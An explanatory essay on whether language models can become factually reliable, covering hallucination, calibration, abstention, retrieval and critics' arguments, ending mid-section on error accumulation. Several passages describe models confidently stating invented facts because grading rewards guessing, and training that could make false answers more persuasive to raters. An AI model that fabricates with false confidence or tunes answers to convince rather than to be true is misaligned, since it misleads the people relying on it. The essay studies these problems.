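# Whether language models can become factually reliable, and how they turn training text into knowledge

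## What the question is and where it came from

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next word is, and it writes by picking one word after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training. People often ask them factual questions, and researchers have disagreed for years on whether larger and better-trained models will eventually state only what is true when asked for nonfiction.

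The disagreement took its present shape in 2019 and 2020, around two models from OpenAI. The first was GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, about 8 million web pages, and that it could stay coherent for a page or more. The paper also listed failures, such as the model sometimes writing about fires burning under water. About half its samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on technical or obscure ones.

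*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly GPT-2 could get facts wrong. Given part of an article about soldiers of the American Civil War, the model continued it with a Captain James J. Dall, "born in Virginia in 1829 during the Revolution", which had ended in 1783. Dall joins the army in 1836, aged seven, and is promoted to second lieutenant in 1867, although he is already a captain, which is a higher rank. The researchers drew the article at random and printed what the model produced. Another sample, on Spanish history, wrongly puts a Ferdinand IX at a Battle of Poitiers in 1189 and, in the same sentence and with the same assurance, correctly dates Saladin's conquest of Jerusalem to 1187.

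GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion adjustable numbers, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. GPT-2 had correctly answered 4.1% of the questions in Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the new model reached 29.9% with worked examples in its prompt. Scores on this and two similar tests rose smoothly with model size, which the paper tentatively attributes to larger models absorbing more knowledge. The results were some evidence for OpenAI's 2019 guess that more data and computing power would help.

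Others saw the same fault in GPT-3, expressed more fluently. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, described to GPT-3 a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." They concluded that more data would produce "a better, more fluent approximation to language" but not trustworthiness. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay compared the model to an improv actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know. Some enthusiasts gave GPT-3 questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2, found that it handled them well, and drew the opposite conclusion from Marcus and Davis.

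Current language models still hallucinate, although it would be unfair to judge them by older examples such as Captain Dall. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) acknowledged that GPT-5 still does so, but significantly less than its predecessors.

### Why a likely sentence need not be a true one

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole text:

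p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The training program goes through real documents and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a token rated at 50% gives a penalty of 0.7 and one rated at 1% gives 4.6. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's weights to lower the penalty. Everything the model retains from its training text is in those weights. The only other information it has is the text in its context window, the stretch it can take into account at one time. GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens, less than a short magazine article.

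A model with only this training is called a base model, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 were both base models. Today's assistants then go through post-training, in which developers use examples and rewards to train the model to answer questions and follow instructions rather than just continue text. Developers often use post-training to reduce false statements too.

A base model might be given the words "Captain James Dall was born in Virginia in" after training on text that includes hundreds of soldiers' biographies but nothing about Dall. The text gives it no way to determine the year, but it can learn how often such soldiers were born in each year. Over many sentences of this kind, training penalizes the model least when its probabilities match those frequencies. If thirty years are equally likely, each gets a probability of one thirtieth, which is exactly right as a prediction. But a biography needs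 a year, so the program that writes the text picks one, and that year will be wrong about 29 times in 30. The text then states the date confidently, with no sign of the uncertainty in the model's probabilities.

People who write biographies without knowing the birth date usually leave it out. The training text therefore has few examples of writers saying that the year is unknown, which would be the only accurate continuation here.

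The same procedure works well for "The capital of France is", because nearly every document that continues those words continues them with "Paris". *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) states the general rule that a continuation will be factual only if the single plausible continuation is the correct one. Its examples come from GPT-neo-2.7B, a model of about GPT-2's scale, which also completed "The capital of France is not" with "Paris". It completed "The capital of Switzerland is" with "not as impressive as most other European cities", which would be plausible in a travel blog. The rule is a little too strict, since plenty of prompts have many true continuations. It is enough for nearly all the probable continuations to be true, which requires a context that limits what could plausibly come next and writers who are mostly right about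 the subject.

### Weights as a store of facts

Before GPT-3, researchers had noticed that the narrowing often works, and asked whether a model could replace a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as entries such as "Dante, born in, Florence". *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) turned such entries into sentences with a blank and had models fill it. Google's model BERT did about as well as a knowledge base that standard software had extracted from relevant text. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts et al., 2020) trained models of up to 11 billion weights to answer whole questions without consulting documents, a setting it named closed-book, and asked whether bigger models store more.

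Some of the early success came from items that were easy to guess. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that on one large set of facts BERT filled 32.5% of the blanks correctly, but only 23.3% once the easy items were removed. On a smaller set its score halved, from 11.4% to 5.7%. *BEAR* (2024) points out that the test also accepted only one-token answers and suited models built to fill blanks, which GPT-2 and its successors are not. The idea of drawing facts from a model's weights has survived these corrections. A Llama model wrote LLMpedia's *Civil War* article from its weights alone, as part of an encyclopedia, and the article carries a notice that it may contain hallucinations.

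### What "accurate" can mean

People who argue about whether models are accurate are often arguing about different properties.

One is knowing the answer. This is usually called accuracy, and it is measured as the share of questions a model answers correctly, such as GPT-2's 4.1%.

Avoiding false statements is different from answering questions correctly. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never say anything false, but it would score zero on any quiz. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a model can easily avoid errors if it doesn't have to provide information.

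Another question is whether a model is faithful to a document that the user supplies. When Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 summarize news stories, it confused details such as how many cars were in a crash, or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. The correct details were in the context window, so the model did not need to have stored them in its weights. A summary can also be faithful but false, if the article it summarizes is false. Researchers call a statement that contradicts the user's prompt an intrinsic hallucination, and one that contradicts the training data or the outside world an extrinsic hallucination.

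Finally, someone who relies on a model wants it to be right every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. When Marcus and Davis recast the grape juice story as a multiple-choice question with a long preamble, GPT-3 correctly called the mixture safe. They argued that even if the model had the knowledge all along, a user can't tell in advance which wording will bring it out. Avoiding every error is even harder in long texts. If each claim in a twenty-claim article has a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the whole article has only about a 36% chance of being free of error.

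A hallucination, in the broad sense that covers all of these cases, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The word is an odd one, since nothing here resembles a human perceptual experience, but it has stuck. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. It is easy to miss how much abstention matters if one looks only at accuracy. Suppose two models take the same ten-question quiz:

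| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Guessing model | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Both models have an accuracy of 40%, so they would tie on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. But the guessing model made six false statements and the cautious model made one. Someone who acts on every answer they get will be right 80% of the time with the cautious model and 40% of the time with the guessing model.

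OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scored two points higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign of when its answer is unreliable. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence, stated or implied, and the share of its answers that are right: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. Radford and colleagues found GPT-2's probabilities well calibrated even though it got almost everything wrong, and on the 1% of questions where it was most confident it was right 63.1% of the time.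 Of its thirty most confident answers, which they printed, twenty-two are correct, against an average confidence of 59%, so on this small sample the model was if anything underconfident. Its errors include naming California as the largest US state by land mass and Janet Yellen as the person who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve. But this confidence appeared only in the probabilities, which an ordinary reader would never see. The text gave the answers "Charles Darwin" and "Janet Yellen" in the same way, with no sign of how confident the model was in each.

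Davis tested whether GPT-3 could put that uncertainty into words when asked. He told the model to answer what it knew, to say "I don't know" to meaningful questions it couldn't answer, such as the name of Abraham Lincoln's barber, and to flag pure nonsense. When GPT-3 offered an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis thought it sorted the questions better than chance but not reliably, and warned that the sample was very small.

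### Two questions in one

Whether models can become factually reliable is therefore two questions.

One question is whether the model acquires the knowledge at all. A fact has to be in the training text, training has to store it in the weights, and the model has to be able to use it when a question is worded differently from the original document. These steps can fail separately. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART, a model of the same generation as GPT-2, had trouble both remembering details and answering questions about the details it had remembered. Scale plausibly helps here, and defenders of scaling had in mind evidence like the jump in Natural Questions scores from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

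The other question is whether a model outputs only knowledge. Storing more knowledge can't settle this, because some subjects, like Captain Dall, will always be missing from the training text. In 2025 OpenAI treated the two questions separately. It argued that accuracy will never reach 100%, since nobody can determine the answers to some questions, but that hallucination is not inevitable, since a model can abstain. Critics who think text prediction inherently produces falsehoods doubt that a model can judge reliably enough when to abstain.

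## The case that models will become factually reliable

People who expect language models to become factually reliable have different reasons. Some think that bigger models with more training text will learn enough about the world to get things right. OpenAI's researchers argue that models guess because developers reward guessing, and that they could instead admit what they don't know. Others take the more practical view that a model should look things up and check them, as a careful writer does. These views are compatible, but each relies on a different mechanism, which would remove different errors.

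### Learning about the world by predicting text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when it released ChatGPT, made a well-known case for scale in 2023. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well requires understanding "the underlying reality" that produced the text. He accepted that prediction is statistics, but argued that to compress the statistics of text, a model has to capture the features of the world that produce them. He reasoned that because people's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, a good enough predictor will learn something about those too.

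He made the point more practically in a talk that April, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). "We want understanding, but we can optimize prediction," he said. His reason was that it is hard to define what it would mean for a neural network to understand something, but easy to measure how badly it predicts the next word.

Captain Dall, a soldier invented by GPT-2 who joined the army at seven, shows how this might work for facts. Real biographies almost never describe recruits that young, so a model that can work out ages from dates will give such a story a lower probability. That leaves more probability for real text, which reduces the model's training penalty. The same skill helps it predict obituaries, court records and family histories, and uses far less of its capacity than memorizing each document would. Because these documents all describe the same world, a model that keeps getting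 better at predicting them should represent more and more of how that world works.

The argument is weaker for arbitrary facts. A model that can work out ages must still have learned the year a particular soldier was born. For such facts, the case for scale is that larger models recall more, as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 on Natural Questions suggested. Sutskever said at Stanford that the networks of 2023 already had far broader knowledge than any human, but that people learn more from much less data. He thought a person might learn calculus from two textbooks and 200 exercises, while a network needs a great many math books. Needing so much data is a problem for learning facts that appear in only one or two documents.

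OpenAI has said it expects scale to remove errors in things that follow consistent patterns. Spelling and matching parentheses do, so large models rarely get them wrong. To show how facts without a pattern differ, OpenAI compares the model to a program that sorts photos of pets. The program can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labeled photos, but it can't work out each pet's birthday from any number of them.

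If scale is enough, false statements should become steadily rarer as models grow, even if developers don't change the rewards or add search. Contradictions like the one about Dall's enlistment should be among the first to disappear. If ever larger models kept making false statements about subjects their training text covers well, that would count against this view.

Some people saw such evidence in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had higher hallucination rates than its earlier reasoning models. The company didn't really understand why, according to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*. But OpenAI had not simply made an older model bigger, so the result is weak evidence about scale. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) quotes Sanders, an advocate of faster AI adoption, who thought such a model hallucinates more because "it's going to take more swings at the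 plate". If so, the models may have made more errors because they attempted more answers, not because they had learned less.

Confidence in scale was highest a few years ago. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" (reprinted in a critical Fortune article, 2025). He was talking about AI in general, not factual accuracy. Sutskever was more careful even in 2023. He compared language models to a self-driving Tesla, which seems to do everything but still has a long way to go on reliability. He thought it unlikely that the models would disappoint economically by 2030, but guessed that unreliability would be the reason if they did. In a later interview with Patel he described his new company as "squarely an age of research company", and the commentator saanyaojha, in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, took his view to be that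 pure scaling had reached diminishing returns. His 2023 argument about what prediction can teach a model may still be right, even if he no longer thinks that size alone will be enough.

### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and his co-authors at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that a model doesn't have to know everything to avoid hallucinating. They expect base models to make errors even if their training text contains none, but they call hallucinations "inevitable only for base models". As an example, they describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It says "I don't know" to everything else. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

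According to the paper, this hasn't happened because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and a model that abstains has none. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses when unsure will therefore rank higher. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still lead graders to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

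Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a good test for hallucination would fix the problem. They compare hallucination with a harmless bad habit, starting too many answers with "Certainly". One extra test is enough to fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's other scores. But declining to answer does lower a model's scores on nearly every major benchmark. They therefore want to change the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance, as the SAT did in earlier years.

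Models can avoid errors by admitting uncertainty only if they have some idea of when they are likely to be wrong, and there is evidence that they do. As a base model, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that its confidence closely matched how often it was right. It became less calibrated after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. OpenAI also argues that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate, and that calibration may be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

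This view predicts that a developer could greatly reduce a model's false statements by penalizing wrong answers in training, without making the model larger or losing many correct answers. OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA fits this prediction, since gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini at nearly the same accuracy. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. The newer model also gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it attempted. Perhaps OpenAI had trained it to answer even at low confidence, or perhaps it couldn't tell which of its answers were likely to be right. If models still made this many confident errors after heavy penalties for them, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI's account.

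Some errors also have better remedies than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, telling it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3 every time. Models receive the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as separate letters, which makes counting the letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

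### Looking things up

Careful writers look up a soldier's date of birth, and language models could do the same. With retrieval, a program finds relevant documents and places them in the model's context window. If one of them gives the soldier's birth year, the probable continuations narrow to that year, much as they narrow to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The model can therefore use facts that training didn't store in its weights, including facts newer than the model.

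Few people treat storing data outside a model and retrieving it as a rival to the other views. When Patel asked Sutskever about the method, he said it seemed promising. Crovitz made a fuller case for it in *AI gets accurate* at the end of 2023. He is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which rates news sources. His staff had tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on a sample of false news stories, and the models spread the falsehoods between 80% and 98% of the time. Microsoft then gave its assistant, Copilot, access to NewsGuard's ratings and its catalog of false claims. Crovitz reported that Copilot often cited highly rated sources on news topics and identified claims from the catalog as false. He gave no percentage for Copilot, and his company sells the data, so his report is better evidence of how the method works than of how much it improves accuracy.

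Crovitz also described a false story from November 2023, when a Pakistani website reported the suicide of Moshe Yatom, a fictional psychiatrist to the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The report included details of a suicide note and an unfinished manuscript. The site had apparently used AI to rewrite a satirical article from 2010, and Iranian government broadcasters repeated the story. Any model that searched the web for Yatom's name that month could have found several false reports of his death.

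If models can become reliable by looking things up, the largest gains should come on recent events and on facts that few training documents mention. A small model with search should make fewer false statements about them than a much larger one without it. The view would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if models often contradicted the documents they were given, as GPT-2 did when it summarized news stories. It would also be weaker if models guessed whenever a search found nothing. OpenAI agrees that search reduces hallucinations, but points out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess after a failed search.

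Checking an answer after writing it may matter as much as searching beforehand. In May 2025 a lawyer representing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to apologize in court because Claude, used to create citations, had got names and titles wrong. A person or program can easily catch such errors by comparing each citation with the work it cites.

### The forecasts and how they turned out

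Several industry leaders have predicted when models will become reliable. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?", and Gary Marcus offered to stake $25,000. Crovitz quotes Marcus as saying that Suleyman then defined "largely eliminated" as still getting things wrong 20% of the time. On an ordinary reading, the forecast failed. In September 2025 OpenAI still called hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models". If a 20% error rate is allowed, the result depends almost entirely on how hard the questions are.

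Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his forecast in Delhi the same month. *Tech experts are starting to doubt…* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that a computer scientist, Ganesh Bagler, asked him about invented recipes. Altman expected to get the problem "to a much, much better place". "I think it will take us a year and a half, two years," he said, and "at that point we won't still talk about these". Models did improve, but people were still talking about the problem two years later, when Axios published its June 2025 article on why AI was still making things up.

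Other forecasts were bolder. Marcus says that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered in 2023 to bet any amount that hallucinations would be gone in three months, then declined a $100,000 wager. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) gives only Marcus's account. Fortune (April 2024) reported that Raza Habib, a former Google researcher, thought hallucinations would be solvable within a year. A year later the leading models still had them. Habib also thought models could be useful without a solution, and he wanted those meant to propose new ideas to make some things up. That is reasonable for brainstorming but doesn't help someone who has asked for facts.

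In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though he said that it "really depends how you measure it" and that models' errors are more surprising. Business Today (2025) reports that he cited internal tests in which Claude models beat people on factual quizzes. The claim is hard to judge because most hallucination benchmarks compare models only with each other, as BusinessGhana points out. A quiz is also a poor comparison, since people outside a quiz can usually avoid subjects they know nothing about. Amodei conceded that the confidence with which models present false statements might be a problem.

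Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has gone further, telling CNBC that generative AI is "no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* rejects this, and OpenAI's own figures contradict it. After OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, the model's responses were about 68% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, according to van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*. This is a large improvement, but the figure is relative, so it could mean a fall from 25% of responses to 8% or from 2.5% to 0.8%.

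Amateur forecasters have been more cautious than the executives. On a play-money prediction market, traders at one point put the probability of a "yes" on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* at 8%. They have put it at 45% for a successor, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* The successor's creator plans to judge whole products rather than models alone, so a system that relies on search could count.

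### Truthfulness without omniscience

Marcus wrote that if Suleyman's 20% was the best the industry could do, the law should hold companies responsible for all of their models' errors. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues had already suggested a more lenient rule, under which norms or laws could require developers to build systems that avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are false statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as too likely to be false.

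The proposal starts from the way people hold each other to the truth. Social norms discourage lying, and laws punish some kinds of falsehood, such as fraud, perjury and defamation. Whether someone lied depends on what they believed and intended, which is hard to establish for a person and may not even be well defined for a language model. Negligence is easier to assess, because an evaluator can ask whether a statement was false and whether a reasonably well-built system would have caught it, without settling what the model believed.

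This is a much lower bar than knowing everything. A model that has never seen anything about Captain Dall can meet it by saying that it doesn't know when he was born, or by writing the biography without a birth date. Stating a year that has one chance in thirty of being right would be negligent, because a competent system could have recognized the odds. But repeating an error found in every good reference work is probably not negligent, since nothing available to the model would have exposed the mistake. The standard therefore fits well with OpenAI's argument about abstention, and *Truthful AI* suggests retrieval from trusted sources as one way to meet it.

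The standard can also become stricter as the technology improves. A mistake that no system could have caught in 2021 might be plainly negligent once cheap models can check for it in seconds. But a developer could meet the standard in a given year while its model still produced many false statements, as long as competing models couldn't have detected them either. Readers might then trust the approved model more than they should.

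Someone also has to decide what is false. *Truthful AI* proposes institutions that would evaluate systems before and after release, and warns that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. This risk is smallest for birth dates and court citations, where evaluators can check a record, and greatest for contested political claims.

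## The case that falsehood is built into text prediction

All the methods described so far for making models reliable require the model, or something attached to it, to separate likely truths from likely falsehoods. Some critics think a program that predicts text can't do this, however large it is. Their reasons are quite different, so they expect different errors.

### No record to check against

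In ordinary software, a database of actors would list Harry Shearer's birthplace as Los Angeles, and a program writing his biography would copy it from there. Marcus argues in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025) that language models have no such records. Nobody can point to where a model stores all its information about one person, or to a procedure for updating it. In his view, the model reconstructs each sentence from statistics about words and has nothing to check the sentence against.

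A real case came in 2025, when Shearer sent his friend Marcus an AI-written biography of himself. It correctly credited him with voices on *The Simpsons* and with playing the bassist in *This Is Spinal Tap*, but it called the bassist David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls, and it called Shearer British. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus says he thinks the nationality error arose because many entertainers are British, so "British" often appears near words for entertainers. Captain Dall's birth year was nowhere in the training text, but thousands of web pages cover Shearer's life. If more text can prevent any errors, it should have prevented this one. It isn't entirely clear which system wrote the biography. Marcus first attributed it to Google's AI Overviews and later, less certainly, to ChatGPT. AI Overviews works from search results, so if it wrote the biography, it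 may have misread its sources.

Marcus and Davis first tested their view on GPT-3 in August 2020. *GPT-3, Bloviator* printed only a few failures, but *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) included all 157 tests. They judged 71 of GPT-3's continuations reasonable, 70 clearly unreasonable and 16 flawed. When the man in their story added bleach to his cranberry juice, GPT-3 at its most predictable setting sensibly wrote that he ended up in the hospital, but when he added grape juice, it wrote that he died. Marcus and Davis called their totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be hard, and had thrown out any that AI Dungeon, a game running on a version of GPT-3, answered well. The tests are good evidence that GPT-3 made such mistakes, but they don't measure how often it made them.

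The blogger Scott Alexander later gave six of the failed prompts to a newer GPT-3, which got four right. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never decline. They reran 80 examples, and GPT-3 succeeded on 50%, up from 45% in 2020. The new version strayed off topic less and made subtler mistakes, but it did worse on some examples. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six are there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

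Their objection to Alexander is fair, but it also applies, less strongly, to their own list, because they had dropped the questions an early GPT-3 could handle. Retests of published questions have another weakness, since developers can read the questions. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about Trump's tweets that GPT-3 had once answered with nonsense about corn and krill prices. On the retest, it gave the same sensible answer every time.

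Marcus restated the view in May 2026 in *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a World Science Festival conversation with the physicist Brian Greene. He said that calling Shearer British was statistically "not a bad guess", and that making good guesses is what language models do, but that a better system would notice the thousands of documents it had that contradicted the guess. He expects errors to level off instead of disappearing, and cited a 92% honesty figure for Anthropic's Claude, which he took to mean an 8% error rate. Greene asked what the figure had been two years earlier, and Marcus didn't know. One number can't show that progress has leveled off. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November 2026, Marcus allowed that reliability might be improving, but doubted that it would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That forecast is about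 money, so it could come true even if models became very accurate.

The best reply to Marcus and Davis is that a model can hold a fact without holding a readable record of it. Marcus accepts that models have "some kind of knowledge", often more than a person has. He also credits a 2023 study that looked inside a model of the board game Othello and found that it seemed to keep track of the board, but he knows of no equivalent for anything more complicated. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen can't jump over a knight in chess, yet it made that move in a reader's game. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes a model that gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York without an accurate map of the city. When the researchers closed some streets and added detours, its performance fell sharply.

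These failures are real, but they mostly concern situations that change or are new to the model. Shearer's birthplace never changes, so a model that loses track of a chessboard might still recall it reliably. Finding out how training stores such facts requires experiments.

A model could also avoid the error without a record. If its weights gave some support to both "American" and "British", it could leave out the nationality. Marcus told Greene that language models give no measure of confidence. The text they write usually doesn't include one, but even GPT-2's probabilities contained a fairly good one. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI partly agree with Marcus, since their example of a system that never hallucinates is a database with a calculator. But Marcus thinks something like a database is necessary, whereas they think a model that can recognize its own uncertainty would be enough.

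Marcus argues in *Humans versus Machines* that a model would make some errors "even with perfect data", a claim that resembles later mathematical results. He therefore predicts that larger models working closed-book will keep making mistakes about well-documented people and events. He has often cited made-up references as an example of the same fault, but recent evidence on references counts against him. Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), reports a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references. Nearly half of the weaknesses the study examined had disappeared, on average about 16 months after a paper first described them. Marcus, however, credits most recent progress to conventional software that developers put around the models. If search removed the false references, the study would not refute his claim about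 models alone, which only closed-book tests can settle.

Alexander thinks this kind of argument never ends. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus quotes him complaining that critics pick tasks said to require true intelligence, a bigger model does them, and the critics pick new ones. This is a reason for both critics and optimists to write down their predictions in advance.

### Words without the world

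Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks the problem is more basic than record-keeping. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". On this view, any meaning a reader finds in the output comes from the reader.

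The argument behind the phrase comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, which Bender wrote with Alexander Koller in 2020. They define meaning as a relation consisting of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what the speaker intends to convey with it, usually something about the world outside language. Training text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a learner trained on it has no way to work out how expressions match intents.

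They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two people on separate desert islands talk through an underwater telegraph cable, and a very clever octopus taps it. After listening for long enough, the octopus cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. It manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks that person, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't work out which reply would help her.

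If this is right, a model can detect whether a sentence resembles other sentences but not whether it is true. One reply is that a model can learn more from text than the octopus story implies. Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that a model could learn these relations from text. Someone who has never been to Paris can learn that it is the capital of France and is upriver from Rouen, and can draw correct conclusions from both facts.

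Defenders of language models don't need to show that a model understands text to argue that it can be accurate. An almanac has no understanding, yet nearly everything in it is true. A program can get the capital of France right by copying what people write. Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, it doesn't follow that the output must be false. Their argument is stronger when a user asks about something nobody has written down, because the program then has no true sentence to imitate.

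The octopus argument also applies only to learning from text alone. Bender and Koller conceded that computer code containing unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input, would give a learner a partial link to what the code means. Developers now train models on images as well as text and reward them for code that passes its tests, so these models have more to learn from than the octopus did.

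The argument doesn't specify a size at which understanding would appear, and it implies that more text should improve the small talk but not the advice about the bear. If very large models trained only on text gave sound advice in situations unlike any in their training data, that would be strong evidence against the argument. A high score on questions about well-known facts would not be, since imitation could produce that too.

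### Indifference to truth

Some philosophers object to the word "hallucination" and prefer "bullshit", in the sense Harry Frankfurt gave it in his essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt adds that bullshit needn't be false, but the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. For example, a student who bluffs through an oral exam is pretending to report what he knows, and he is still bluffing when he happens to be right.

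Marcus and Davis called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit" in 2020, and a few weeks later Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020) connected the model to Frankfurt. Hicks, Humphries and Slater make the case more fully in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argue that programs like ChatGPT can't be concerned with truth, and that developers designed them to produce text that looks as if it were meant to be true.

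Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit from hard bullshit. In the University of Arkansas' *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries explains that soft bullshit is anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing, which requires something like an intention. Hicks and colleagues think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind and possibly the hard, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, which objects to applying Frankfurt's category to language models.

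The soft kind describes a base model rather well, since truth influences its output only because people often write true things.

The description of language models as indifferent to truth fits less well once developers train them to abstain. If developers penalize wrong answers more than "I don't know", an answer's truth directly affects how the weights change. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini but got almost as many questions right, so most of its abstentions were probably on questions it would have got wrong. A system wholly indifferent to the truth couldn't have abstained so selectively.

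Hicks and colleagues could answer that the model still doesn't care about the truth, and outputs "I don't know" only because training rewarded it. They may well be right, but a thermometer doesn't care about the temperature either, and people trust it because the temperature controls the reading. If not caring about the truth is enough to make a model's output bullshit, then even a model that was never wrong would produce bullshit, and the label would not indicate how accurate a model is.

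The criticism is more useful when applied to the rewards used in training. Human raters who can't check an answer may prefer the more convincing one, and training will then favor whatever convinces them. This makes the "bullshit" view testable. If it is right, making models larger without rewarding truth should make their false answers more persuasive and no easier for readers to tell from true ones. A model that expressed more doubt in exactly the cases where it was more often wrong would be evidence against the view.

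### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has a mathematical reason for pessimism. He presented it in talks in 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He supposes that each token a model writes has some chance e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and that the text never gets back. If the chances are independent, then

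P(no error in n tokens) = (1 − e)ⁿ

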